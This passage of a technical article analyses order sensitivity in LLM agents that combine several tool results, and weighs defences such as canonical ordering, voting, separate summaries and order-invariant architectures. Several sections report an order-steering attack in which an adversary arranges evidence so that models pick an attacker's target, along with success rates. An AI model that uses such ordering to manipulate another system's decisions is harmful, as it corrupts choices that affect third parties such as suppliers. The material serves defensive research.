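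Shuffling removes the influence of response times on the average decision, but each decision then depends on a random draw. Two suppliers with identical records could get opposite verdicts, which would be hard to defend to the rejected one. The runtime should at least log the order it used so someone can reproduce the prompt.

Random order is more useful for measurement because it lets a developer compare live decisions across orders without the problem described in the audit, where well-known suppliers were more likely to have a cached profile. Shuffling the results of low-stakes requests for a few weeks could provide the data for choosing a fixed order.

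### A vote over several orders

To take a vote, the runtime runs the model on several prompts, each with all the results in a different order. It returns the decision that gets enough votes and otherwise abstains. Moafi and Vashagh used all 24 orders and required 16 votes. That takes 24 model calls, but they can run at the same time.

With this vote, Qwen3 chose the attacker's target, the equity programme, in 70% of decisions and abstained in the rest. Each time it chose the programme, at least 16 of the 24 prompts had led to that choice. It had never chosen the programme when it read the reports one per turn in their natural order. In a separate test, the vote chose the programme in 9 of 10 decisions. A vote finds the choice the model makes under most orders, which can differ from its usual choice. Because the task has no correct answer, the experiment can't show which choice is better.

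A vote also strengthens whatever leaning the model has. If each of the 24 prompts independently had an 80% chance of leading to approval, the vote would approve the supplier about 96% of the time. This helps if the leaning is right and makes the errors more consistent if it is wrong.

If the system abstains because no decision gets two thirds of the votes, the case is probably close enough that a person should look at it.

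### How many orders are enough

Four results can be read in 24 orders, so a vote over all of them is practical. Ten results have 3,628,800 orders, which would take 42 days to run one after another at one second per call. An eleventh result would multiply that time by eleven.

Sampling avoids this growth. The theorem from Wu and colleagues about averaging over orders gives the expected error of an average over $k$ random orders as

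$$\varepsilon \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad C \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $C$ is the standard deviation, across orders, of the probability that the model gives a certain answer. The worst case arises when half the orders always lead to one answer and half to another, which is close to what Qwen3 did in the tree-planting task. Even then, 2,500 orders bring the expected error down to 1 percentage point. The formula doesn't include the number of results, so under this bound ten results need no more samples than four.

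A majority decision may need far fewer replies. If 80% of replies across random orders favour approval, the majority of five replies will also favour it 94% of the time. If only 55% do, it takes about 270 replies for the majority to favour approval 95% of the time.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how well averaging works in practice. They studied small, fast models that read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each. Their experiments reordered answer options instead of evidence, so the results are a better guide to how the methods compare than to the size of the effects in a supplier check.

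One measure of a model's sensitivity to order is the gap between its average accuracy and the share of questions it answers correctly in every order tested. Across seven sets of questions, the gap was 10.4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Averaging the model's probabilities over two random orders reduced the gap to 7.0 points, over four to 5.0 and over eight to 3.5. Average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 68.7%. With long documents, however, averaging over eight orders increased the median response time from 0.4 to 3.3 seconds.

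On questions with ten options, eight random orders left a smaller gap (7.8 points) than ten rotations (8.7 points). Rotating a list puts each item in every position once, but Liu and colleagues think the rotations did worse because they keep most of the options in the same relative order.

Correcting for position after the model answered didn't work either. One method adjusted the probability of each position according to the model's general preference for it, and the gap grew to 12.5 points. Another method left the gap at 10.4 points. Sensitivity to position seems to have depended mostly on the individual question, so a developer can't simply measure a model's preference for first place and subtract it.

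### Separate summaries

The remaining remedy splits the work. The model summarises each result in its own call, without seeing the others, and a final call reads the summaries in canonical order. In symbols, the decision is

$$y = g(h_0, z_{c(1)}, z_{c(2)}, \dots, z_{c(n)})$$

where $h_0$ is the task, $z_i$ is the summary of result $i$, $c$ is the canonical order and $g$ is the final call. The arrival order doesn't appear anywhere in this formula.

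Four results need at least five calls. Moafi and Vashagh planned for five calls with Terra and Claude and six with Gemini and Qwen3. An agent that reads one report per turn also takes five. The runtime can summarise each result as soon as it arrives, so in the supplier check three summaries could be ready before the court record comes in.

This was the most effective remedy against steering. It removed the effect of the fixed attack order: Gemini's target choices fell from 27 in 30 runs to none, and Qwen3's fell from 30 to none. Against the strongest orders, every model chose the target at or below its natural rate except Terra, which chose it in 3% of runs instead of 0%.

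But Gemini chose the target in 37% to 47% of runs without an attack, so a rate of zero isn't its normal behavior. The summaries pushed it away from the target, which counts as a success in a test that measures only steering toward the target. Moafi and Vashagh measured this change separately and found that the distribution of Gemini's choices without an attack shifted by 0.30, meaning that 30% of its choices would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. With 30 runs in each batch, chance alone would typically produce a shift of about 0.1.

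Separate summaries can also lose connections between results. For example, the registry might list a director who is also a defendant in an unrelated case in the court file. A model that summarises the court file alone may drop that name because nothing in the file shows that it matters. Asking for all names, dates and amounts in every summary would help, as would letting the model request the original text in the final call. Moafi and Vashagh suggest a version that does further analysis only when the summaries conflict or the decision is uncertain, but they have not tested it.

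For each remedy, the table lists the largest reported increase over the natural target rate in tests against the strongest attack orders.

| Remedy | Model calls for four results | Largest increase in these tests | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical order | 1 | Gemini, 37% to 60% | The fixed order may favour one decision |
| Random order | 1, with a single prompt | Qwen3, 0% to 40% | Identical cases can get different decisions |
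| Vote over all orders | 24 | Qwen3, 0% to 70% | The vote strengthens the model's leaning |
| Separate summaries | 5–6 | Terra, 0% to 3% | Summaries can omit details that matter in combination |

For the supplier check, canonical order is the sensible starting point because it takes little extra work and is reproducible. Separate summaries are worth testing if the audit still finds large differences between fixed orders, or if the results are long.

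### Choosing the canonical order

Any fixed rule stops response times from setting the order, and alphabetical order does this as well as any other. If the order affects the model's decisions, the best way for the developer to choose is to test several orders on past suppliers whose later record is known and pick the one that gives the most accurate decisions. The developer then confirms the result on suppliers not used in the first test.

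*Attention Basin* (2025) offers a more general method, which measures how much attention a model gives to each position and places the most relevant document where attention is highest. As Cuconasu and colleagues found with factual search, such schemes may achieve little because misleading passages also look relevant. For example, a supplier's own profile may match the question "Is this supplier reliable?" more closely than a court judgment does.

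LangChain's example sorts results by reliability, but putting the most reliable source first gives it more influence only if the model has a primacy bias on that task. If the model instead discounts what it has already read, the most reliable source would have the least influence. In the earlier calculation for such a model, the first of four results counted only an eighth as much as the last.

A single score also can't describe a source's reliability on every question. A company registry may be excellent on directors and addresses but contain nothing about unpaid debts. If the score falls whenever a source is slow or times out, sorting by it would also let response times affect the order again. It is clearer to write each source's reliability next to its result and test whether the model takes it into account.

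### Models that ignore order by design

A language model gets information about order from each word's position number and from causal attention, so making it ignore the order of its documents requires changing both. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives interchangeable items the same position numbers and blocks attention between them. This should remove the effect of order, except for small differences that rounding could cause.

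Liu and colleagues tested a similar design, called tree attention. The model processes each option in a separate branch, which can draw on the question but not on the other options, and compares all the branches at the end. A model trained this way had the same average accuracy as the ordinary one, 67.9%, and reordering the options never changed its answers. Adding tree attention to the ordinary model without retraining reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. Tree attention made each training step take about 1.2 times as long and raised the median response time with long documents from 0.41 to 0.60 seconds.

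The branches need access to the question. When Liu and colleagues processed each option without it, the order of the options still didn't affect the model's answers, but accuracy fell to 60.5%. The model did especially badly on questions such as "Which of these is *not* ...?", where accuracy fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

Isolated branches work much less well with documents than with short answer options. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier design of this kind, Set-Based Prompting, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without retraining it. With Set-Based Prompting, the model answered 42.5% of questions correctly when given 10 documents, 26.3% with 20 and 14.1% with 30, while the unmodified model stayed between 50% and 56%. The model processed each document without access to the others, so it had to combine all the information at the end. *Parallel Context-of-Experts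 Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which processing documents separately is faster but breaks the interaction between them.

RoToR keeps that interaction. It arranges the documents in a circle in canonical order and treats each in turn as the last one, so the model can use all the other documents when it processes each one. With 30 documents, Llama's accuracy stayed between 59.0% and 59.5% regardless of the useful document's position. Sorting the circle by relevance instead of alphabetically changed accuracy by less than two points.

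A model that ignores order can also lose the benefit of seeing the useful document first. An older Qwen model scored 73.1% when the useful document came first among 30 and 52.5% to 58.6% when it came later. With RoToR, the same model scored 57.0% to 62.8%. A developer who uses that model and can put the most useful document first does better without RoToR. Llama scored higher with RoToR even when the useful document came first, at 59.2% instead of 55.6%.

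Ties can also occur inside the model. PINE, an earlier design, orders documents by similarity, which the model itself calculates. Yoon and colleagues found that rounding left 42% of the documents tied with others, so the original order could affect the result again.

The order of some inputs also carries meaning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where some questions end with options such as "none of the above", RoToR reduced Llama's accuracy from 68.3% to 63.2%. Yoon and colleagues recovered the loss by running both the ordinary model and RoToR and taking the more confident answer. But the combination's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 65.1% when they reversed the options, almost as large a drop as the ordinary model's. An agent's runtime can likewise rearrange separate sources, but it should keep the pages of one court judgment or the messages in one email thread in sequence.

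*Set-LLM* (2025) retrains a model with modified attention and position numbers, and reports no loss of accuracy even in the least favourable order. All these designs require access to the model's internals, so developers who use a commercial model through its interface can't apply them. The published tests mostly use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't known how much accuracy, if any, today's strongest models would lose.

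### Training a model to give consistent answers

Training can reduce order sensitivity without changing the model's design. The simplest method is to train on each question several times with its options shuffled. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, four shuffled rounds narrowed the gap between average and worst-case accuracy only from 10.4 to 9.5 points. Four rounds without shuffling widened it to 14.2, so shuffling helped. But the repetition seems to have made the model fit its training questions too closely, since accuracy on unfamiliar question sets fell from 59.5% to 57.1%.

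Other methods focus on cases where order causes problems. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) runs a model on each training question in more than one order and keeps only the questions where its answer changes. It then trains the model on those questions through reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers developers want.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, applied the idea to retrieved documents. For each training question, they ran the model on all 120 orders of five documents and grouped the runs by the model's internal state just before it answered. They then generated one answer from each group, which required about a third as much labelling as checking the answer from every order. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the correct answer to its most common wrong one and to answer "I don't know" when the documents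 did not contain the answer.

On one set of factual questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 40.8% to 48.1%. Ordinary preference training on correct and incorrect answers reached 44.8%, so more than half of the gain was unrelated to order. Shuffling the documents at random reduced the trained model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

Although that average loss is small, the model is still highly vulnerable to some orders. In a test with 1,000 questions, Zhang and colleagues kept the useful document in one place and measured how often reordering the others produced a false answer. Training reduced the rate from 50.8% to 28.3% when the useful document came first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last. A random shuffle rarely produces a harmful order, but an attacker who can choose the order may find one. Consistency training is therefore a poor substitute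 for a canonical order, though the two can be used together.

### Adding up the evidence outside the prompt

A program can combine evidence in a way that doesn't depend on order at all. The model reads each result in a separate call and estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that result would be if the supplier were risky than if it were sound. The program then adds the logarithms of the ratios:

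$$\log O = \log O_0 + \sum_i \log r_i$$

Here $O_0$ is the odds that the supplier is risky before the agent sees any evidence, $r_i$ is the ratio for result $i$, and $O$ is the final odds. Suppose the odds start even and the ratios are 4 for the court record, 1/4 for the profile, 2 for the news and 1 for the registry. The final odds are then 2, or a 67% chance that the supplier is risky, in whatever order the results arrive.

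The arithmetic is sound only if the ratios are accurate and the results are independent. If the news story only repeats the court filing, its ratio should be 1 and the final chance should be 50%. The model reads only one result per call, so it can't detect the repetition, and the program needs information about which reports share a source.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to handle such repetition within a prompt. The prompts contained invented reports and stated which ones were copies. The researchers calculated the exact Bayesian answer for each case and trained the models to match it, to ignore copies, and to give the same answer when two new pieces of evidence swapped places. Compared with training on Bayesian answers alone, this reduced the error in the models' response to new evidence by 41%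 to 44% and the drift in their estimates after eight repeated reports by 89% to 91%. These figures reflect all the training goals together, so they don't show how much the training on order contributed.

The agent also has to judge how far to trust each source. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, built a memory that learns this from experience. A central model consults six other models, and the memory estimates how likely each adviser is to be right on the current question. It stores past outcomes in two sums:

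$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum x x^{\top}, \qquad b = \sum s x$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the adviser, the question and the answer, and $s$ is 1 if the answer proved correct and −1 if it didn't. The term $\lambda I$ sets how cautious the reliability estimates are before there is any evidence. These estimates depend only on $\Lambda$ and $b$, which are sums, so the order in which the agent learned the outcomes doesn't affect them. An old outcome therefore counts as much as a recent one, even if the adviser has since improved.

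The central model uses these estimates to give less attention to unreliable advisers, and it ignores all the advisers when it seems likely to do better alone. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters on the harder tasks, where it scored 66.5% without advice.

| Share of advice replaced with misleading answers | Advice without the memory | Advice with the memory | How often it used advice with the memory |
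|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The memory needs checked outcomes, although about 170 were enough for a clear improvement. It also needs access to the model's internal states and attention. The memory is independent of order, but the central model still reads the advisers' current answers in a prompt, where their order can affect its decision. A supplier agent with such a memory could learn from past cases that the court search is more reliable than the profile, but it would still need a canonical order for the new court record and profile.

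## Waiting only for the results a decision needs

An agent that waits for every result takes as long as its slowest call, and each extra call adds another chance of a long delay. If the agent makes ten independent calls, each with a 1% chance of exceeding its own 99th-percentile response time, all ten stay within their limits in 0.99<sup>10</sup> of runs, or 90.4%. In the other 9.6%, at least one unusually slow call delays the whole agent.

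### What waiting for everything costs

*The Tail at Scale*, an article about keeping Google's services fast, applies the same calculation to 100 servers, where 63% of requests would get at least one slow reply. It also gives measurements from a real service that sends each request to a very large number of servers. A single server replied within 10 milliseconds 99% of the time. For 99% of requests, all the replies arrived within 140 milliseconds and 95% of the replies arrived within 70, so half of the wait was for the slowest 5%.

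Agents' tools vary even more. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, 70% of Claude's tool calls finished in under a second. Only 4.9% took more than a minute, but they accounted for 92% of all tool time.

In the supplier check, the court search determines how long the agent waits if it waits for every result. The cached profile could take 450 times longer than usual without delaying the decision. If the court search varies as it did in the deadline example, even a clean search takes 29 seconds or more in the slowest 1% of runs. If the company searched ten such courts at once, the median wait would rise from 9 seconds to 19, even though no court was slower than before.

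One way to shorten the wait without letting the agent decide early is to send a second copy of a request if the first has not returned after a short delay, as Google's engineers do. In a test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, this cut the 99.9th-percentile time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 with only 2% more requests. The second request helps when a busy server causes the delay but, like a retry, doesn't help when the supplier's file is large.

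A runtime can also start a tool before the model has finished requesting it. Nichols, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, use a small model to predict the main model's next call. They prove that an application doing this on its own can at most double the speed, because it can save the model's time or the tool's time but not both. The gain is much smaller when the tool takes most of the time. If the main model needs 1 second to write the court request and the small model needs 0.2 seconds, the total falls from 10 seconds to 9.2.

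Google's search service sometimes answers without waiting for its slowest servers, because any one server has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding the best result. The supplier check has only one source of court records, so answering without it is much riskier. But while the agent waits for those records, it can start on the parts of the task that don't need them.

### How Confluent Evidence Acquisition works

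Ren and colleagues designed Confluent Evidence Acquisition (CEA) for agents that can make only a limited number of searches. Applied to the supplier check, it has five steps:

1. *Split the question.* Before results arrive, a planner divides the task into subquestions. One could be whether the company is what it claims to be (identity), and another whether it has a history of legal trouble (legal).
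2. *Assign the evidence.* Each result belongs to the subquestion whose call returned it. Identity gets the registry entry and the profile, and legal gets the court record and the news. This assignment stays fixed during delivery.
3. *Reason when a subquestion's evidence is complete.* A separate line of model calls, called a branch, handles each subquestion. It starts when the last of its own results arrives, reads them in canonical order, and never sees the other branch's evidence or notes.
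4. *Allocate the shared search.* Each branch either answers or proposes a search. If only one search is available, it goes to the highest-ranked branch that wants it, in a ranking fixed before delivery. The search can start once every higher-ranked branch has declined, even if lower-ranked branches are still working.
5. *Combine the answers.* The search result goes only to the branch that requested it, which then gives its answer. A final model call reads all the branches' answers in a fixed order.

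The time this saves depends on the ranking. Suppose each branch reasons for 3 seconds, only the identity branch requests a search, the search and revised answer take 4 seconds, and the final call takes 2. The table shows the time in seconds from the original request.

| Event | Wait for everything | CEA, identity ranked first | CEA, legal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity branch starts | 9 | 2 | 2 |
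| Identity branch proposes a search | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Search starts | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Identity branch answers | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Legal branch answers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Final answer | 18 | 14 | 18 |

If the identity branch ranks first, the search runs while the agent waits for the court record, which saves 4 seconds. If the legal branch ranks first, the search can't start until that branch has read the court record and declined to search, so the final answer comes no sooner than with full waiting.

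### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that, for a fixed plan, the arrival order does not affect the joint probabilities of the branches' decisions, the search that runs and the final answer. Each branch receives the same text in every arrival order, so its chance of making each proposal stays the same. The ranking then selects the same winner from the same proposals, the search returns the same documents, and the final call receives the same answers in the same order.

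The proof depends on three conditions:

- *The model's reply depends only on the request.* In symbols, $P(Y \mid X, H) = P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is the full request, $Y$ is the reply and $H$ is everything that happened earlier in the run. A provider that switched to a smaller model at busy times would break this condition.
- *The same query always returns the same documents.* This holds for a frozen index but not always for a live search engine.
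- *All the initial results eventually arrive.* If the court search misses its deadline, the legal branch has different evidence.

Two runs can still give different answers by chance, and a bad plan can produce the same mistake in every arrival order.

Like separate summaries, separate branches can hide connections between results. The developer could give the legal branch a copy of the registry entry so it can compare the directors with the defendants. This would add almost no delay, because the branch has to wait for the court record anyway, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the assignment is fixed in advance.

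### Why a fixed number of early results can waste evidence

A simpler rule would let the agent act after a fixed number of results, such as two out of six, but require it to behave the same way whichever results came first. Ren and colleagues show that this rule can force an agent to ignore useful evidence.

An agent might receive two results for each of two suppliers. One is a news article about the industry, the same for both suppliers. The other is a registry entry naming the director, Lee at one company and Novak at the other. The agent has to use its only search after reading one result, and the useful search is for the director's record.

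For arrival order to make no difference, the agent must act the same way after reading the article as after reading either Lee's or Novak's registry entry. It must therefore act the same way after both entries, although they name different people. If one search can find only one director's record, the agent fails at least half the time on average, even when it has just read the right name.

With ten suppliers and ten different directors, it would fail at least 90% of the time. The general bound is

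$$\text{average loss} \ge \Gamma - \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the lowest average loss any single choice could achieve across all the cases, which is 0.5 for the two suppliers. Two sets of early results are linked if they could come from the same supplier, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's choices may differ between them. The term $\rho$ is the average number of links between each case and a common set of early results, which is 1 in the example because each registry entry links directly to the article.

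If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the average loss is at least 0.4. The agent could then search for Lee 60% of the time after reading Lee's entry and 40% of the time after reading Novak's. Ren and colleagues also construct cases where the average loss equals the bound, so no stronger bound of this form can hold for every task.

This is a worst case. If every supplier needed the same first search, $\Gamma$ would be zero and consistent behaviour would carry no penalty. CEA avoids the problem by waiting for particular results instead of a set number of results, so a branch never has to act on whichever results arrive first.

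### How well it worked

Ren and colleagues first tested CEA on comparison questions with subquestions they had defined themselves. When agents acted after two of six results, changing the arrival order added 21.5 percentage points of disagreement between retrieved documents with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 24.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. With CEA, the figures were −0.2 and −0.7, so changing the order had no more effect than repeating the same order.

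In a more realistic test with GPT-5.6 Luna, a planner received only the question and wrote the subquestions and first searches itself. The test used 100 questions from each collection.

| Questions | Accuracy, acting early | Accuracy, waiting for everything | Accuracy, CEA | Extra disagreement with CEA | Plans with two subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 38.5% | 47.9% | 51.1% | 0.6 points | 38 |
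| HotpotQA | 38.9% | 42.0% | 42.5% | −0.2 points | 5 |
| MuSiQue | 26.8% | 25.8% | 26.8% | 1.0 point | 8 |

CEA kept the extra disagreement within 1 point of same-order variation on all three collections. It was up to 12.6 points more accurate than acting early, but its advantage over waiting for every result was too small to distinguish from chance.

If a plan has only one subquestion, CEA waits for all the evidence. This happened in 62 of the 2Wiki plans, 95 of the HotpotQA plans and 92 of the MuSiQue plans (last column). Some of these plans, including 45 on MuSiQue, were fallbacks used after the planner produced an invalid plan. The results are therefore stronger evidence for waiting than for waiting separately on each subquestion.

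In controlled comparisons where every question had two subquestions, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 87.7% correctly with CEA and 76.4% when it waited for all the results and took one set of notes. Most of the gain came from how CEA organises the work rather than from keeping separate notes for each branch. When the two branches shared notes and the rest of the procedure stayed the same, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% for CEA in the same test. Separate notes used 40% less input text than shared notes.

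With CEA and GPT-5.6 Luna, the first subquestion decision came 8.7 seconds earlier than when the same program waited for all the evidence. But the average time to the final answer fell only from 27.3 seconds to 26.5, or 3.1%, because the final call still needs every branch. Accuracy was about 88% either way. CEA saved no time when all the results arrived together and 1.4 seconds when the top-ranked branch's results came first. Only 16% of the searches started before all the initial results were in.

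A developer who needs only the final answer will probably find full waiting simpler and almost as fast. CEA helps more when a subquestion's answer is useful on its own, for example when a caller wants to know whether a company is registered and can wait for the rest.

### Why the first branch to finish should not get the search

Ren and colleagues also tested a version of CEA that gave the shared search to the branch that proposed one first. They removed a necessary document from each branch's evidence, so both branches proposed a search in more than 80% of runs.

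This rule added 21.6 percentage points of disagreement between the documents that different runs retrieved, compared with a fixed ranking. The branches' queries were still for much the same things, and changing the arrival order barely affected whom or what they were about, but it did affect which branch finished first and therefore which query ran.

Accuracy was almost identical, at 74.1% with the first-finisher rule and 74.5% with the fixed ranking. No single search found both missing documents, so each rule left one branch without the evidence it needed. Checking only accuracy would therefore have missed the difference between the rules. When the researchers removed a document from only one branch, both branches requested the search in about 1% of runs, and the two rules performed equally well.

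The problem can be harder to see when one source is always slow, because repeated runs will agree with one another. In the supplier check, the identity branch has its evidence after 2 seconds and the legal branch after 9. Under a first-finisher rule, the search would go to the identity branch almost every time both branches needed it, so the legal branch would hardly ever look up a lawsuit.

Ranking the identity branch first to save time would have the same effect. The ranking should reflect which search matters most to the decision, even if that takes a few seconds longer. If an extra search uses few resources, each branch can have its own, so the branches don't compete. The same reasoning applies to anything else that branches share, such as a spending limit or a quota of database requests.

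### Answering now and reopening the decision later

If a search takes longer than the time limit, the agent can give a provisional answer and reconsider it when the result arrives. The simplest method is to add the result to the existing conversation, but several experiments suggest that this is unreliable.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) changed the user's request while an agent was planning an event, arranging travel or publishing a report. Each change contradicted something the agent had already done. Another model scored the outcome from 1 to 5.

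| Response to the change | Quality | Completed actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Add it to the conversation and continue | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undo everything from the first conflicting action, then replan | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 |

Undoing only the conflicting part worked about as well as a full restart and preserved far more work. It beat simply continuing by 0.18 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.03 with GPT-4o mini. The changes came from users, who state what they want, whereas an agent that receives a court record late has to work out which conclusions the record affects.

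Agents have difficulty handling subagent reports that arrive late. Zeng and colleagues scored agents' responses to such reports from 0 to 100. The average was 29.1 when the late report contained authoritative information and 21.3 when a complete result followed a partial one. Some of the low scores come from runs that ended before the report arrived.

Models can react too little or too much when they reconsider a conclusion. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with exceptions, GPT-5 mini recognised in 95.4% of the relevant turns that new information weakened a conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer in only 20.3%. By contrast, models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) overreacted to new data.

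Models can also abandon a conclusion that is still correct. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to pick a candidate who had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did, and then withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should not have changed, accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the answer should have changed, accuracy was 93.1%. Brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Across four kinds of task, telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about 3 points when the answer should have stayed the same. These were mostly small, older models, so current ones may do better.

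It is therefore safer to decide again in a new prompt that contains all four results in canonical order and leaves out the provisional answer. If the early run made no extra searches, this prompt can be identical to the one the agent would have received after waiting for all four results. The early answer then can't influence the later decision, and deciding again requires only one extra model call. If the early run did search, the runtime should also leave out the documents it found and let the agent search again.

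The runtime must also track what has already used the provisional answer. *MemTX* records which summaries, beliefs and actions depend on each belief. When a belief turns out to be wrong, MemTX withdraws the dependent beliefs, marks the summaries for rebuilding and logs which actions need reversing and which can't be reversed. The runtime has to carry out the reversals itself. MemTX can't trace a dependency that nobody recorded.

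An action may also stop being reversible while the agent waits. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, say an exact reversal requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. When they tested a case where someone else edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work.

An agent that delays irreversible actions must wait for the right event. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) let voice agents run lookups while the user is still speaking, but hold back tools that change anything. This made agents using commercial models 1.3 to 1.7 times faster with a small loss of accuracy. The held tools can run once the user has finished speaking, the model has stopped revising its plan, and any calls whose outputs they need are complete. If a deposit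 tool takes only an account number and an amount, those conditions don't make it wait for the court record, so the developer would have to add that dependency.

### Choosing how long to wait

Whether an agent should wait for more results or act without them depends on the stakes, whether it can undo the action, and whether the time limit allows for the slowest relevant result. The estimate of that wait should use a high percentile of response times, such as the 99th, because the median doesn't show how long slow responses take.

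| Stakes | Can the agent undo it? | Time limit | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | Long enough for every result | Wait for all, then decide in canonical order | Experiments show that waiting makes searches more reproducible; holding the action rests on reasoning |
| High | No | Long enough for every result this action needs, but not for the others | Wait per subquestion | Experiments for searches and answers; reasoning for payments and other actions |
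| High | No | Too short for a result the action needs | Hold the action, report that the check is pending, and pass it to a person if necessary | Reasoning |
| High | Yes, until others act on it | Too short | Prepare a hidden draft, and release it only after the late result arrives | Reasoning, with support from the file-recovery tests |
| Low | Yes | Long enough for every result | Wait for all, or per subquestion if partial answers are useful | Experiments on accuracy, reproducibility and speed |
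| Low | Yes | Too short | Answer provisionally, then decide again in a new prompt | Reasoning; experiments show problems with revising in the same conversation |

The last row has the weakest direct support, because none of these experiments tested a late tool result with a new prompt. A developer can test it on the stored cases from the audit. For each supplier, the agent gives a provisional verdict on three results, then decides again in a new prompt with all four. The developer compares these final verdicts with those of an agent that waited for all four results. They should differ no more than two sets of waiting runs differ from each other. If they differ more, something from the early run is still affecting the later decision.
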